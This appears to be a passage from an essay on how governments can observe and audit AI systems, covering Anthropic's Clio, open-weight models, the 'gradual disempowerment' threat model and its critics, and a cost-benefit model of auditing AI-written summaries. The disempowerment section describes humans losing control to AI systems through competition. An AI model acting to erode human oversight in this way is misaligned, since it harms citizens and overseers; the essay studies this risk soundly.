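The companies that run popular chatbots also have a record of society that no ministry has. People ask chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, often before they tell anyone in authority. Anthropic studies these conversations with a program called Clio. A model summarizes each conversation without identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Staff see only groups large enough to hide individuals.

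Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found that about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and fewer than one in 1,000 could seriously distort someone's beliefs about reality. A health ministry would want to know if the rate of severe vulnerability doubled in one region. Anthropic could notice within days, while a national survey might take months.

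Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, matches conversations to the tasks that make up different jobs to show which work people are giving to AI. A similar study of ChatGPT, published by OpenAI that year, found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent in June 2025. An employment ministry could hardly have learned either of these things from tax returns.

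These pictures are imperfect because people who use Claude are not a random sample of the population, and they may confide more as they get used to it. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in feedback users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether AI's effect on people had changed or different people were sending feedback.

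Officials can read what the companies publish. They can also use legal orders to obtain particular people's conversations, which may help them solve a crime but from which they can learn little about the country. For anything else, they generally have to ask the company and trust its answer, which is displaced observability even if the company is honest.

Privacy makes checking harder. A government that could read every conversation could audit Clio, but it could also look for dissenters. An independent auditor could, for example, ask 500 volunteers to hold conversations about an invented problem and see whether it shows up in the company's figures. That would test whether the system detects a new concern without the auditor reading anyone else's messages.

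### A model the government can keep

A ministry could solve several of these problems with open-weight models. It can download them and run them on its own computers, keep one version as long as it likes, store its own logs and let researchers examine the activations. No supplier can switch off its copy. In 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, a model with open weights and documented training data, so governments don't have to rely on companies to train models either.

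The best closed models are usually more capable than open ones, but this matters less for simple work such as sorting consultation responses. An open model that does this work slightly worse may still be the better choice, because officials can find out where it fails and correct the totals.

Staffing is the harder problem, because somebody has to maintain the computers, fix security flaws and test the model. A ministry that hires a contractor for this work may end up just as dependent. Brookings found that the American government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. The ministry would also still have to read samples, because open weights don't show what a model will omit.

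A ministry that needs a closed model for some work could negotiate for some of the same things. The contract could require the supplier to keep each version available for two years, give notice of changes and store the logs on the ministry's computers. A large government buying for many departments should be able to get these terms. A small town probably couldn't, and might do better to share an open model with its neighbours.

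### Does competition punish those who check?

Even a government with skilled staff and its own model might decide that checking slows it down. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies in this way without any AI seizing power. They observe that governments have served people partly because they needed people's help. States depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so even an autocrat needs enough of them to cooperate. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens.

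They expect competition to drive the change. A company that waits for people to approve each decision would lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on slow human officials would fall behind its rivals. Leaders who want to keep people involved would therefore lose ground. Governments would still have ministers and oversight boards, but the systems they oversaw could become too complicated for people to review without more AI. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need its help just to find out what the rules required.

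How a state raises revenue also affects what its rulers will want to know, since Scott's early modern states surveyed their societies largely to tax them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes from AI to an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their money. Such a state would watch a few companies closely but would have less reason to find out whether people in remote areas were getting poorer, even if AI made it cheap to do so.

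Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise, and he thinks a society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect the economic and political pressures to overwhelm it.

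Jedlička's objection works best for harms that people can see. Workers who lose their jobs know it, and they can strike or vote. A community whose complaint disappeared from a summary may never find out, so it has nothing to organise against. But competition is weaker in government than Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires. A ministry that spends an extra week checking a consultation on food labels won't lose customers to a faster ministry. The pressure to act quickly is greater in war or finance, where a week's delay can do serious harm. But mistakes can do serious harm there too, for example if an army skips its checks and acts on a false report.

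Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that the decline could reinforce itself. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement to save time, its people become less able to exercise it, which makes bypassing them look more reasonable next time. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. These figures come from assumed equations, not data on real institutions, so they are not a forecast. But the mechanism is plausible, given what happened to the Polish doctors, and it is a reason to require some human reading even when the model performs well, as Sahoo proposes for important decisions.

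### Who pays for a mistake nobody finds?

An ordinary ministry might stop checking even without rivalry between states. Suppose an audit, in which an analyst spends four hours comparing a summary with a sample of the responses, costs £200. One summary in 50 leaves out something serious, and the analyst notices half of these omissions, so one audit in 100 finds one. If each serious omission costs the public £1 million, perhaps because a badly drafted rule closes some small businesses, an audit saves the public £10,000 on average, which is 50 times what it costs.

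The ministry doesn't pay for the closed businesses, though. It suffers only if somebody traces the damage back to the summary. Suppose this happens for one serious omission in 100, and each case costs the ministry £1 million in legal fees, repeated work and embarrassment. An audit then saves the ministry only £100 on average, so a manager who considers only the ministry's interests won't spend the £200.

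In general, an audit is worthwhile for the ministry only if p × d × e × L > C, where p is the chance of a serious error, d the chance that the audit finds it, e the chance that outsiders would otherwise expose it, L the ministry's loss if they do, and C the cost of the audit. Rare errors have a low p, omissions have a low d because they are hard to spot, and hidden errors have a low e. When an error is all three, the audit is worthwhile only if L is very large relative to C. The calculation does not include the public's loss.

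Experience can make auditing look even less worthwhile. A team that audits 50 summaries a year at these rates has about a 60 percent chance of finding no serious omission that year (0.99⁵⁰). Its manager would then see £10,000 spent and no problems found, although the audits save the public £500,000 in an average year. Fifty clean audits are also weak evidence that the model is safe, because there would be about a 36 percent chance of getting them even if one summary in 50 had a serious gap. And an audit that does find a serious omission creates a document that opponents can request, so a nervous official may prefer not to audit.

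Courts, opposition parties and the press give a ministry more reason to audit because they make exposure more likely and more damaging. If outsiders exposed one serious omission in ten instead of one in 100, the same audit would save the ministry £1,000 on average, five times its cost. A court that struck down a rule based on a faulty summary would also raise L. Weber expected the threat of a parliamentary inquiry to work this way. Caputo's proposal to make judges defer to audited systems would add a reward for checking.

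Outsiders have already exposed a good deal. Freedom of information requests revealed how many asylum summaries had failed the Home Office's checks, and that the Ministry of Defence leaves verification to individual staff. AI can also make such work easier. Haddad uses an AI coding tool to examine the American personnel office's monthly data, and found the collapse in hiring of claims examiners even though government-wide totals looked fairly normal. But outsiders can examine only what they know about and can get. The exemptions for defence and intelligence therefore prevent them from checking some of the systems whose mistakes could do the most damage.

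The people who wrote to the government could also help check the model's work, since each of them knows what they said. A ministry could email every respondent the themes the model had assigned to their response and ask whether anything important was missing. This would cost very little, even for 50,000 people. Some would complain only that the ministry disagreed with them, and bots might reply as well, so an official would have to compare the objections with the original responses. But if five shopkeepers had warned that they would have to close and the model had filed this under "concerns about cost", the shopkeepers would be much more likely to notice than an analyst reading a random sample.
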